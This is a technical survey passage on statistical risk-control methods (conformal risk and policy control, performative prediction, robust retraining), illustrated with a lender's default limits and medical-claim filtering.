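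With K = 2 and η = 0.005, a 10% limit becomes 11%.

To prove this, suppose we knew all n + 1 losses, including the new one. Let λ* be the loosest threshold such that the average of these losses is at most α at λ* and at every stricter threshold. Each case is equally likely to be the new one, so a threshold at least as strict as λ* has an expected loss of at most α, provided it doesn't depend on which case is new. The actual rule uses B in place of the unknown loss, so it always picks a threshold at least as strict as λ*. But that threshold does depend on which case is new, because that case is missing from the calibration data. Switching the missing case moves the threshold by η on average, which changes the loss by at most Kη on average.

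A developer who knows K can restore the original limit. The developer calculates from the data how far one case could move the threshold, multiplies that distance by K, and lowers the target enough to cover the result.

### Measuring stability by the loss

In *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, Angelopoulos (2026), working separately, measures stability by how much the loss changes, while Prinster and colleagues measure how far the threshold moves. Suppose we leave out each of n + 1 cases in turn, choose a threshold from the other n, and record the loss on the case left out. By exchangeability, the average of these losses equals, in expectation, the loss on a new case. If this average differs by at most β from the average loss under a reference algorithm that uses all n + 1 cases, and the reference algorithm's risk is at most α − β, then the real algorithm's risk is at most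 α.

This result covers any algorithm that ignores the order of the data, however many parameters it has. Ordinary conformal risk control with a loss that never rises has a gap of zero, so the result recovers the original guarantee.

For one threshold and losses between 0 and 1, suppose the average loss crosses the limit with a slope of at least v. Leaving out one case changes the average loss by at most 1/(n + 1), so the crossing point moves by at most 1/(v(n + 1)). The expected loss is then at most

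α + K/(v(n + 1)).

With K = 2, v = 0.5 and 999 cases, the excess is 0.004. The theorem also requires every looser threshold to be clearly over the limit. Otherwise, one case could move the choice to a distant threshold that barely passes. The safe-first search has a similar weakness at stricter thresholds, where one case can determine whether the search gets past a peak in the average loss.

Without assuming smoothness, Angelopoulos restricts the choice to a grid of thresholds and bounds the excess over the risk limit at order 1/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 101 grid points, the bound is 0.075 for 1,000 independent cases and 0.008 for 100,000. A lender with a 10% limit and 1,000 cases would be guaranteed only that the risk is at most 17.5%, so this result is mainly useful for large samples.

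Neither result is a special case of the other. Prinster and colleagues point out that their search is always at least as cautious as his one-threshold rule, and that stability under replacing a case is generally a weaker requirement than stability under removing one.

Angelopoulos also treats a problem equivalent to the lender's limit on defaults among approved loans. Let the loss be α for a rejected applicant, 0 for an approved applicant who repays, and 1 for one who defaults. The average loss is at most α exactly when the default rate among approved applicants is at most α. For this loss, the excess over α is at most 2·max(α, 1 − α)·J/(n + 1), where J is the expected value of the largest number of places the cutoff can move in the ranking of scores when one case is removed. With α = 0.1, J = 5 and 999 cases, this bound is 0.009. Angelopoulos adds that figure directly to the permitted error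 rate among accepted cases, but the derivation seems to require dividing it by the share accepted first. For a lender that approves half its applicants, the bound on the excess default rate among approved loans would then be 0.018.

### Filtering medical claims

Prinster and colleagues tested their search on answers to medical questions by GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI language model. GPT-4o had split the answers into claims, and the dataset's creators had checked each claim against reference answers. The loss was the share of retained claims that were false. Over 25 random splits of the data, the average loss stayed at or below each risk limit tested. The search also kept at least as many true claims as two alternatives did, and often far more.

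One alternative was the version that replaces each case's loss with its highest value. The other was Learn Then Test, which needs a wider margin because it tests each threshold separately and gives a high-probability guarantee.

The result is encouraging, but the theorem doesn't fully explain it. The share of false claims in a single answer jumps whenever the threshold removes a claim, so no finite K exists for this loss unless the developer smooths it first. Even for a smooth loss, K depends on the cases the system will meet, so a developer will usually have to guess it.

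### Capping a policy instead of tightening a threshold

Many losses don't involve a threshold. If a laboratory proposes a protein that cells can't produce, no setting will change that. The laboratory can only propose such proteins less often. Conformal policy control, the main method in Prinster and colleagues' paper, therefore adjusts how often the system takes each action.

A policy gives the probability π(a|x) of taking action a in context x. The developer starts with a safe policy π₀, whose risk is known to be at most α, and a new policy π₁, trained to perform better but possibly unsafe. The capped policy is

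π_κ(a|x) ∝ min(π₁(a|x), κ · π₀(a|x)).

The cap limits the new policy's probability of each action to κ times the safe policy's. The developer then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A very small κ gives the safe policy and a large one gives the new policy, so a larger κ is less cautious, unlike a larger λ.

Suppose a lender picks the size of each loan at random. Its safe policy makes 80% of loans small, 15% medium and 5% large. A new policy, which should earn more, would make 20% small, 30% medium and 50% large. The default rates for the three sizes are 2%, 10% and 30%. Each default counts as a loss of 1, and the limit is 0.10.

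| Cap κ | Small | Medium | Large | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (safe policy) | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0.046 |
| 1 | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 0.085 |
| 1.5 | 40% | 45% | 15% | 0.098 |
| 4 | 28.6% | 42.9% | 28.6% | 0.134 |
| 10 (new policy) | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0.184 |

At κ = 1, large loans are two and a half times as common as under the safe policy, because the cap applies before the rescaling.

The lender doesn't know the default rates, but it has records from the safe policy. To estimate the risk under some cap, it gives each past loan a weight w = π_κ(a|x)/π₀(a|x). At κ = 1.5, each small loan counts as half a loan and each medium or large one as three. The calibration rule then picks the largest κ for which

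(Σ wᵢLᵢ + w_max · B)/(Σ wᵢ + w_max) ≤ α

at that cap and at every smaller one. The terms with w_max treat the next case as having the largest possible weight and the largest possible loss.

Suppose the lender has 1,000 records that match the true rates exactly, with 16 defaults among 800 small loans, 15 among 150 medium loans and 15 among 50 large ones. The rule gives κ ≈ 1.47. The lender would then make about 41% of its loans small, 45% medium and 15% large, and its true risk would be 0.097.

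The search has to start from the safe end because the risk doesn't always rise with κ. If medium loans defaulted 30% of the time and large ones only 5%, the risk would be 0.064 under the safe policy, 0.165 at κ = 2, and 0.119 under the new policy. With a limit of 0.12, the new policy would be acceptable, but the search would stop well before reaching it.

### Why the cap replaces an unknown slope

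Suppose the lender raises κ by 10%. Before rescaling, each action's capped probability rises by between 0 and 10%, and so does their total. After rescaling, each probability is therefore multiplied by a factor between 1/1.1 and 1.1. If each action still has the same consequences, the risk can't rise by more than 10% of its value, whatever the loss is. This limit on how fast the policy changes follows from the definition of the cap, so the lender doesn't have to know K.

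Stability is still necessary. Let η_κ be the average change in the chosen cap, as a fraction of its value, when one calibration case is replaced. Prinster and colleagues prove that

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) · η_κ.

The theorem requires a safe policy with a risk of at most α, losses between 0 and B, and a smallest cap that passes the calibration rule, which the developer can check. Any action possible under one of the policies must also be possible under the others.

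In the lending example, one more default among the large loans would lower κ from 1.47 to 1.34, but most replacements change it by less than 1% or not at all. The average change is roughly 0.8%, so the theorem limits the expected loss to about 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008 ≈ 0.107. With ten times as many records, replacing one case changes κ by about a tenth as much, and the limit falls to about 0.101. The lender can estimate η_κ by rerunning the calibration with different cases left out. But η_κ depends partly on the population, so the guarantee still requires some assumptions about the world.

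The method can make an action more common only if the safe policy already takes it sometimes, so it cannot loosen a lender's strict cutoff. If the safe policy has a strict cutoff of 0.4, it approves applicants above 0.4 with probability zero, and κ times zero is zero, so no cap would let the lender approve them. To loosen its cutoff this way, the lender would first have to approve a few risky applicants at random, which would also give it some of the repayment records it is missing.

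A program can draw from the capped policy without calculating the rescaling factor. It draws an action from the new policy, keeps it with probability min(1, κπ₀/π₁), and draws again if it rejects the action. At κ = 1.47, the lender's program would keep every small loan, 73% of medium ones and 15% of large ones, and would reject about half of all draws. This matters for protein sequences, because there are too many possible sequences to add up their probabilities.

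### Data from a series of policies

After the first update, the lender's records come from more than one policy, and each new policy depends on the results of earlier ones. The distribution of actions in the next case therefore depends on past data, and the old and new cases are neither independent nor exchangeable. Researchers call this feedback covariate shift.

The exact weights allow for this because they are calculated over every order in which the cases could have occurred. Each order's score is the product of the probabilities that the successive policies would have given to the actions in that order. A case's weight is the share of the total score that comes from orders in which it is last. The theorem relies on these weights, but even 20 cases have more than two billion billion orders. Prinster and colleagues' program instead treats all the past data as if they came from one blend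 of the past policies, and estimates w_max from a sample. Their paper doesn't show how much this approximation can weaken the guarantee, so the experiments matter more than usual.

In an active-learning test, a model selected which records to learn from in three datasets, on robot arms, aircraft wings and healthcare use. It favoured the records with the most uncertain predictions. To make the task hard, the researchers defined "infeasible" records so that these were often the uncertain ones. With infeasible selections limited to 20%, the capped policy kept their share at the limit while the model's prediction error fell. In some cases the final error was lower than without the cap.

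The researchers tested sequence design on an artificial problem that imitates the structure of protein design, with sequences of 32 symbols. A small language model proposed changes to a sequence, and they retrained it on the results after each round. The share of infeasible proposals soon rose above 80% when they set no limit on it, but followed the limit when they set one. Limits above 0.6 gave slightly better final sequences than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer trials.

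A limit of 0.6 allows more than half of proposals to fail. That is reasonable when a failure wastes one simulated test, but it gives little evidence of how the method would perform at the limits a bank or hospital would set. A further test on a two-dimensional optimisation problem used a limit of 0.4. A standard method exceeded this limit at all three settings tested, while the capped version stayed well below it and found solutions that were about as good or better.

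### Older bounds that penalise distance

The idea of staying near a safe policy is much older. Prinster and colleagues trace it to work by Kakade and Langford in 2002 on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. In that approach, the new policy's risk is at most the reference policy's risk plus a penalty that grows with the distance between the two. For a single decision, the simplest bound of this kind is

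R(π) ≤ R(π₀) + B · TV(π, π₀),

where TV is the total variation distance between the two policies' actions.

This bound has the same form as the one that uses total-variation sensitivity, but the developer can compute the distance exactly. It is still far too cautious for the lender, because it assumes that every loan whose size changes will default. To keep the right-hand side at 0.10, the lender would have to stop at κ ≈ 0.34, where its true risk is only 0.053. The calibration rule reaches κ ≈ 1.47 because it uses the recorded defaults for each loan size.

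People usually choose the strength of a distance penalty by trial and error. An earlier method capped the likelihood ratio but left the user to tune the cap. Tuning it by deployment means trying policies that may be unsafe, and the best-looking result from many trials may be luck, as with the 50 thresholds. In conformal policy control, the user sets the acceptable risk, and the method computes the cap from data the safe policy has already produced.

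### From average to high-probability control

Conformal policy control limits the average risk over all the calibration samples the lender might have drawn. In the lending example, a bit over 40% of possible samples give a cap above 1.6, where the true risk exceeds 0.10. The average can still be close to the limit because other samples give caps that are too strict.

In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) aim for a risk within the limit with probability at least 1 − δ in each round. They start with a finite list of candidate policies, estimate the risk of each, and look at the largest underestimate on the list,

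T = max over candidates of (true risk − estimated risk).

Let q be a value that T exceeds with probability at most δ. The method keeps only candidates whose estimated risk plus q is at most α, and returns to the safe policy if none remain. With q = 0.025 and α = 0.10, it keeps a candidate with an estimated risk of 0.07 but drops one at 0.08. Whenever T is at most q, every remaining candidate is safe, so the developer can choose the one with the highest reward without weakening the guarantee.

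That argument is exact for any sample size, but only if the developer knows q. Guo and colleagues estimate q with a Gaussian multiplier bootstrap. The program multiplies each case's contribution to the estimation error by a random number from a normal distribution, adds up the results for each candidate, and records the largest total. After many repetitions, it estimates q as the value that a share δ of the recorded totals exceed. An ordinary bootstrap would resample the cases themselves, which would scramble the order in which earlier results led to later policies.

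The estimate of q is accurate only as the amount of data goes to infinity, so the theorem gives no guarantee for any particular number of cases. It also needs a fixed list of candidates, action probabilities that stay above some minimum, and policies that stabilise over time. It is weakest in the early rounds, when a lender has the least data and a poor policy could do the most harm. Because δ applies to each round separately, a lender that runs the method for 20 years at δ = 10% should expect up to about two years over the limit, even if the approximation were perfect.

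For the lender with 1,000 records and δ = 10%, a margin based on the normal distribution would lower the cap from 1.47 to about 0.9, before any allowance for comparing several candidates. The true risk in this case is 0.082.

Guo and colleagues also approximate the exact weights by building a table of the probability that each past policy gives to each past action, then rescaling its rows and columns in turn until each adds up to 1. The last row supplies the weights. This takes far less computation than listing every order, but it treats the series of policies as fixed, when a different order of results would have led to different policies. They prove that an upper bound on the variance of their risk estimate is no larger than the corresponding bound for ordinary weighting, provided the rescaling doesn't make the weights more uneven. This doesn't prove that the variance itself is lower, though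 it was in their test on breast cancer diagnosis.

In that test, the limit on missed cancers was 4% and the program started with only 50 cases. The version of the method that controls average risk stayed within the limit from the start, while competing methods needed more data to do so. The high-probability version had the lowest risk of the methods compared on breast cancer diagnosis, choosing stocks, and answering safety questions. It met its target in all three, although the safety-question test had no feedback because its policies were fixed in advance.

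They also repeated the medical-claims test, with 1,000 random splits and δ = 20%. Prinster and colleagues' search retained more claims but kept the share of false ones within the limit in too few splits. Learn Then Test, which divides δ among all the thresholds it tests, met the target but was much more cautious. The new method also met the target, with less caution than Learn Then Test. No policy changes in this test, so it supports the bootstrap margin but not the treatment of feedback.

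### When people respond to the policy

All these policy-control guarantees assume that the same action in the same context always has the same distribution of losses. This lets Guo and colleagues cancel every term that describes the world from the formula for the weights, leaving only the policies' own probabilities. Prinster and colleagues state the assumption in a footnote and add that the mix of contexts must also stay the same.

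This assumption is reasonable for protein design, since whether cells can produce a protein doesn't depend on how often a laboratory proposes it. It is also reasonable for checking medical claims, but strategic applicants violate it. Suppose people hear that the lender now makes 15% of its loans large instead of 5%, and some overstate their income to get a large loan. If the default rate on large loans rises from 30% to 45%, the lender's risk at κ = 1.47 becomes 0.12 instead of 0.097. The lender can't detect this change from its old records, however many it has, and knowing its own probabilities doesn't help.

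The change would show up in new records, but slowly. If the lender makes another 1,000 loans, about 149 will be large, and about 67 of those will default. Pooling these with the earlier 50, of which 15 defaulted, gives a default rate of 41%. This is still below the true 45% because the method gives each old loan the same weight as each new one.

In the notation for thresholds, reweighting old data estimates R(λ, λ′), but the lender needs R(λ′, λ′). When only the system's own choice of actions changes the data, the lender can convert the first into the second using probabilities it already knows. When applicants also respond, the lender needs to add a margin for their response, as in Performative Risk Control, and the size of that margin depends on γ.

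## Can the sensitivity be measured, and what if the guess is wrong?

Performative Risk Control is safe only if its safety parameter τ is at least the risk sensitivity γ, and most of the other guarantees also need a limit on how strongly people respond. A lender can get that limit from a model of applicants' behaviour, from past changes to its cutoff, or from a deliberate trial.

A behavioural model can estimate the sensitivity without any deployment. Li and colleagues calculated the limit in their credit simulation this way, using the density of scores and an assumption about who responds. But the estimate depends on that assumption being right. For the lender whose applicants lower their reported scores by 0.1 to get a loan, γ = 1 assumes that raising the cutoff leads a band of applicants as wide as the rise to change their reports. If looser lending also encouraged people to understate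 their risk by more, the band might be twice as wide and γ would be 2. The data collected under the old cutoff would look the same in both cases.

Past cutoff changes are evidence of the sensitivity, but lenders often make them in response to other events. If a recession raised the risk of a fixed rule by 0.01 in the year the lender tightened its cutoff by 0.05, the estimated slope would be 0.2 too low.

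A trial can avoid this problem by using two cutoffs at the same time, for example by randomly assigning one to each city. Everyone in a city has to have the same cutoff because applicants respond to the cutoff they hear about. If the lender drew a cutoff for each applicant after receiving the application, both groups would already have reported the same scores. The trial also needs many cities, since a chance difference between two of them would distort the slope just as a recession does.

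### A trial at two thresholds

Suppose the lender collects n cases under each of two thresholds, λ₁ and a looser λ₂, which are h apart. It computes the average loss of one fixed rule λ on both samples and estimates the slope as

[R̂(λ₂, λ) − R̂(λ₁, λ)] / h.

A loss between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most ¼, so the standard error of this estimate is at most √(1/(2n))/h. With n = 2,000 cases per threshold and h = 0.05, this bound is about 0.32.

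For the lender whose applicants lower their scores by 0.1, a trial could compare cutoffs of 0.40 and 0.45 with the rule held at 0.45. The true risks are 0.125 and 0.151, so the true slope is 0.525. Bad loans are fairly rare here, which brings the standard error down to 0.22. Even so, about 15% of such trials would give an estimate below 0.3, the value of τ that took this lender over its limit in the earlier table. Using a one-sided 95% upper limit, typically about 0.88, would be safer. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 38,000 cases per cutoff.

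Moving the cutoffs closer together makes the estimate noisier. At a distance of 0.01, the standard error can reach 1.6. At 0.20 it is at most 0.08, but the trial measures the average slope between the cutoffs. With cutoffs of 0.40 and 0.60 and the rule held at 0.60, the average is 0.325, because the slope is zero over the first half of that range and 0.65 over the second.

The result also depends on which rule the lender holds fixed. Holding the 0.40 rule fixed would again hide the whole response to a cutoff of 0.45, so the lender should hold the looser rule fixed. It can then also learn from tightening the cutoff, which is safer to try. If it moves the cutoff from 0.40 to 0.35 and evaluates the 0.40 rule on both samples, the slope is 0.475.

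Trials of this kind don't bound the slope at cutoffs the lender hasn't tried. In this example, the slope rises with the cutoff and approaches 1 near 0.9. To extend the result to untried cutoffs, the lender needs a further assumption, such as a limit on how quickly the slope changes. If applicants aim exactly at the cutoff, γ is infinite, but any single trial would still give a finite number.

### Measuring the response while retraining

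*Statistical Inference under Performativity* builds small trials into repeated retraining. In each round, the developer deploys the current model and, for each parameter, a version with that parameter raised by a small step η. The developer then uses the resulting data to fit a response function s(z), which estimates how the log-probability of each kind of case z changes with the parameter. This function is used mainly to estimate the retraining slope g, how far the retrained model moves per unit of movement in the deployed one. For the lender in the first example, g is −0.5.

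The same function would give the local slope of the risk for any fixed rule, since

∂R(θ, θ′)/∂θ = E[ℓ(z; θ′) · s(z)], with z drawn from D(θ).

The choice of η involves the same trade-off as the distance between two cutoffs. With n cases in every batch, the squared error of the estimated g is at most of order

1/√n + 1/(η√n) + η,

leaving out any error from fitting s imperfectly. The middle term is sampling noise divided by the step, and the last is the bias from using a step that isn't infinitely small. The best balance is a step of order n^(−1/4). By this bound, halving the error then takes 256 times as much data, although the method did far better than that in simulations. A model with ten parameters also needs ten extra deployments per round.

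The slope g affects the width of confidence intervals because an error in one round changes the data in the next. For a single parameter, the variance of the retrained model follows V_next = g²V + σ², where σ² is the sampling variance of one round. This variance settles at σ²/(1 − g²), so with g = 0.57 the correct interval is 22% wider than one that leaves out error from earlier rounds.

The researchers tested the method in their simulated market, where higher interest rates deter low-risk borrowers, with 10,000 repetitions and 95% intervals:

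| | Mild response | Strong response |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining slope | 0.008 | 0.57 |
| Typical error in the estimated slope | 0.006 | 0.033 |
| Intervals containing the stable model, training once | 82% | 4% |
| Same, retraining but ignoring inherited error | 95% | 92% |
| Same, full method | 95% | 97% |

In the market with a strong response, the method estimated the slope to within about 6%. In the other market, the typical error was three quarters of the slope, but the estimate was still accurate enough to show that the response is weak.

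These results depend on favourable conditions. The researchers chose s from a family that contained the right answer. In two further experiments, on support for students and on routing questions to a fast or slow mode of a language model, they calculated s from the system's own assignment probabilities. The theory also requires every kind of case to be possible under every model, so it doesn't cover applicants who leave an empty stretch of scores above the cutoff. The interval for the stable model includes a margin based on the factor εb/m, which must hold for all models. The trials measure only the local slope, so this factor must be obtained another way.

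### Testing whether predictions change outcomes

A simpler trial tests only whether a prediction affects the person it is about. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes assigning yes/no predictions at random before training any model, then comparing the two groups' outcomes with a chi-squared test. Random assignment is necessary because a real model gives different predictions to different kinds of people, whose outcomes would differ even without the predictions.

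If the outcome occurs with probability p₀ in one group and p₁ in the other, their formula for the number of people needed per group at a 5% significance level is

N = 3.84 · [2(p₀ + p₁) − (p₀ + p₁)²] / [2(p₀ − p₁)²].

N is 536 for default rates of 20% and 25%, and about 12,500 for 20% and 21%. These figures are too low for planning a trial. The formula sets the expected test statistic equal to the significance threshold, so a trial of that size would miss the effect about half the time. An 80% chance of detection takes roughly twice as many people. Gower-Winter and Krempl call the combinations of rates that a trial of a given size can't distinguish "regions of indistinguishability".

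They found no dataset made for this purpose, so they used records from a fashion website that had placed recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. They treated the placement as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Over the full data, placement had a significant effect in the men's section (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The men's effect was so small that the test detected it in only 52% of samples of 100,000. In the women's section, the test gave a positive result in at most about 4% of samples. This suggests few false alarms if placement has no effect there, but the only evidence for that is the same test on the full data.

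A lender could run the equivalent trial by approving some applicants at random and comparing later defaults on any debt between those approved and those rejected. The difference estimates t, the effect of a loan on the borrower. In the lending model of Mahrous and Di Pietro, multiplying t by the density of scores gives the total-variation sensitivity L. This assumes that a loan has about the same effect on applicants near the cutoff as on everyone else.

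The test can miss effects that cancel out. If a loan raises the default probability by 10 percentage points for half of applicants and lowers it by 10 for the rest, the average doesn't change. The test also can't detect strategic reporting, since both groups applied under the same rule. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that effects varying between people are a problem, and that outcomes may take a long time to arrive.

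### Rejected applicants have no outcome

Missing outcomes can make even a very large trial uninformative. Suppose the lender in the first example, where nobody changes their score, collects samples under cutoffs of 0.40 and 0.45 and judges the 0.45 rule on both. In the sample from the stricter cutoff, it has no repayment records for the 5% of applicants who scored between the two. If it knows their default rate only to within a range of 20 percentage points, the risk is uncertain by 0.01 and the slope by 0.2, more than twice the true slope of 0.09.

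Valdrighi and colleagues narrow such ranges using similar applicants whom the lender approved. They assume that the probability of repayment differs between two applicants by at most L_x per unit of distance between their features. If approved applicants with a score of 0.40 default 30% of the time and L_x is 1.5, a rejected applicant with a score of 0.44 has a 24% to 36% chance of defaulting. At a score of 0.60, the range is 0% to 60%. Every applicant the lender has approved can help narrow the range.

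The lender then retrains on actual losses for approved applicants and near-worst-case losses for the rest. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that if εb/m is below 1, the model eventually stays within κ/(1 − εb/m) of the stable model that full data would give. For a logistic model, κ is proportional to the average width of the range, with the width set to zero for approved applicants. They don't prove that the model stops changing, because the worst-case loss may not be smooth.

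Their worst-case loss uses a softened maximum, log(e^A + e^B), where A and B are the values at the two ends of the range. When the range is narrow, training on this loss is almost the same as assuming the middle of the range. That may be why it works well, but it is a poor upper bound on risk because, even if the lender knew the exact probability, the formula would add log 2 (about 0.69) for every rejected applicant. A lender with a risk limit should use the ordinary maximum.

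In a simulation based on FICO credit scores, with 100,000 applicants per round, the average range for rejected applicants narrowed to about 8 percentage points. After 400 rounds, the method was closer to the full-data stable model than any competing method was, including one that reused older data from approved applicants.

The simulation used the true L_x of 0.15. A lender with a strict cutoff can't learn this constant from its own records, because two populations can match on everyone it approved and differ on everyone it rejected. To estimate it, the lender would need expert knowledge or some randomly approved applicants. A cautious estimate averaged 0.46 with 200 such applicants and 0.21 with 10,000. Using the estimate of 0.29 from 2,000 applicants instead of the true value raised the distance to the stable model from 0.21 to 0.36, but raised the risk by only 0.001.

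Setting L_x to half its true value reduced the distance to 0.16 in that simulation. A lender shouldn't count on the same improvement, since a range that is too narrow may not contain the truth.

Applicants who game the cutoff cause another problem, because the same reported score can then imply different default risks under different rules. The general version of the method accounts for this by widening each range by L_θ times the distance between the rules. This brings back the original difficulty, because L_θ also measures how strongly outcomes respond to the rule.

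### Populations that respond slowly

A trial that ends too soon measures only part of the response. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the new data depend on the previous data as well as on the deployed model. In one of their examples, a fixed share a of the remaining shift happens in each round:

new data = (1 − a) · previous data + a · D(θ).

After k rounds, the completed share of the shift is 1 − (1 − a)^k. If a is 30% per month, a one-month trial measures 30% of the true slope and a three-month trial measures 66%. The lender with a true slope of 0.525 would measure about 0.16 after one month and 0.34 after three.

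The lender could try to correct for this from the monthly changes, each 0.7 times the last, but it would need to know the pattern. In another of their examples, equal groups learn of the new rule one after another. With three groups, a third of the shift happens in the first month and all of it by the third. A population with a = ⅓ looks identical after one month but has completed only 70% of its shift after three.

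The current state of the population can also amplify the response. Suppose next month's average outcome is 1 + 0.6y + 0.6θ, where y is this month's average outcome and θ is the deployed prediction. A one-month trial gives a slope of 0.6, which suggests that retraining will settle. But if the lender kept the same prediction, each unit of θ would eventually move the average outcome by 0.6/(1 − 0.6) = 1.5. If the lender instead retrained every month under squared error, each change in the prediction would be 1.2 times the previous one, so the predictions would never settle.

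If the data respond with sensitivity ε to both the model and their own previous state, their long-run sensitivity to the model can be as high as ε/(1 − ε). Brown and colleagues prove that retraining converges if ε(1 + b/m) < 1, a stricter condition than the usual εb/m < 1.

In a credit simulation with three groups, retraining every round reached the stable model sooner than waiting for the population to settle before each retraining, though waiting took fewer retrainings when the response was not too strong. In an earlier version of the paper, Brown and colleagues also simulated the gradual response with a = 0.7, and strong reactions produced repeating cycles. To measure sensitivity, though, a lender has little choice but to wait for the population to settle or to follow the trial until the changes die away.

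Kehrenberg and colleagues note that this setting resembles reinforcement learning, with the current population as the state and the choice of model as the action. A rule that looks good this year may leave a worse population for next year. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear way to verify that a population follows a fixed response pattern, or to verify the pattern's sensitivity. They suggest reading their theorems as conditional statements about populations that don't react too strongly.

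### Choosing a rule for the worst nearby population

Distributionally robust methods accept that the estimated population may be wrong. Instead of minimising the risk on one estimated distribution D̂(θ), they minimise the highest risk over all distributions within some radius r of it:

minimise over θ the maximum of E_Q[ℓ(z; θ)] over all Q with W₁(Q, D̂(θ)) ≤ r.

In practice, the developer centres the set on the current model's data and repeats the process after each deployment. The result protects the next deployment only if the set contains the data that the new model will produce. A radius of at least ε times the change in the model would guarantee this, so the method still depends on an estimate of sensitivity.

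The lender whose applicants lower their scores by 0.1 has ε = 0.1. If its cutoff is 0.40, it can calculate the worst-case risk of a looser rule by assuming that the defaulters closest to the new cutoff lower their scores just enough to pass.

| New cutoff | Radius | Worst risk in the set | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 0.001 | 0.135 | 0.130 |
| 0.41 | 0.005 | 0.164 | 0.130 |
| 0.45 | 0.001 | 0.140 | 0.151 |
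| 0.45 | 0.005 | 0.176 | 0.151 |

The true distances are 0.001 for the move to 0.41 and 0.005 for the move to 0.45. With a risk limit of 0.15, a fixed radius of 0.005 would block the safe move to 0.41, and a fixed radius of 0.001 would allow the unsafe move to 0.45. A radius that grows with the move allows the move to 0.41 and blocks the move to 0.45. Even then, the worst-case risk for 0.45 is 0.025 above the actual risk, because the set includes populations in which only defaulters change their scores.

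The choice of distance also matters. Some earlier methods used Kullback–Leibler divergence, which, like chi-squared, is infinite when applicants report values that nobody reported before. The distributions within a finite divergence of a sample therefore differ from it only in how often each observed case occurs.

Jia and colleagues use a fixed radius r. For one choice of set, they show that the worst-case problem is the same as ordinary training with an added penalty of r times the Lipschitz constant of the loss times (‖θ‖² + 1). If the penalty has strong convexity ρ, each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εb/(m + ρ) instead of εb/m. In the credit simulation of Perdomo and colleagues, a radius of 0.1 would give ρ = 0.2 and raise the largest permitted ε from 0.027 to 0.127.

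This gain depends on the shape of the set. If only the features in a logistic regression can change, the worst case adds an unsquared penalty, r‖θ‖. That penalty isn't strongly convex, so the theorem would not give faster convergence. The squared penalty comes from a set that also allows changes no real applicant could produce.

Jia and colleagues tested the method on credit data with 200 training cases and about 3,600 test cases. Over 50 trials, it had little advantage when applicants responded weakly, but it did consistently better when they responded strongly. It still diverged when the response was strong enough. Since the method amounts to a squared penalty here, ordinary retraining with a well-chosen penalty might do as well.

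Wang, Wang and Johansson (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, let the size of the set depend on the model. They replace the radius with a charge p(θ) for moving the data, and evaluate each case ξ at the altered case ζ that maximises

ℓ(ζ; θ) − p(θ) · ‖ζ − ξ‖².

A higher charge means a smaller set. There is a proof that retraining and repeated gradient steps both converge to a unique stable model if the data respond weakly enough. If the solution for ζ is approximate, the models end up near that stable model instead. However, the proof has a gap, because it derives the strong convexity of the loss from an upper limit on its curvature when it needs a lower limit. Assuming a lower limit directly, large enough to outweigh the effect of a varying charge, would fix this.

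In their credit simulation, the charge was 30 + 0.1‖θ‖², which lets no case move farther than ‖θ‖/60. Applicants responded as in the simulation of Perdomo and colleagues, moving their features by up to 100 times the model's coefficients. The set was therefore much too small to cover the applicants' first response, and most of the adjustment came from retraining. When Wang and colleagues varied the charge, the share of defaulters that the retrained models caught stayed between roughly 53.6% and 54.3%, and the robust versions caught slightly more than ordinary retraining did. They compared the methods on this share alone, so the small gain may have come from turning away more good borrowers.
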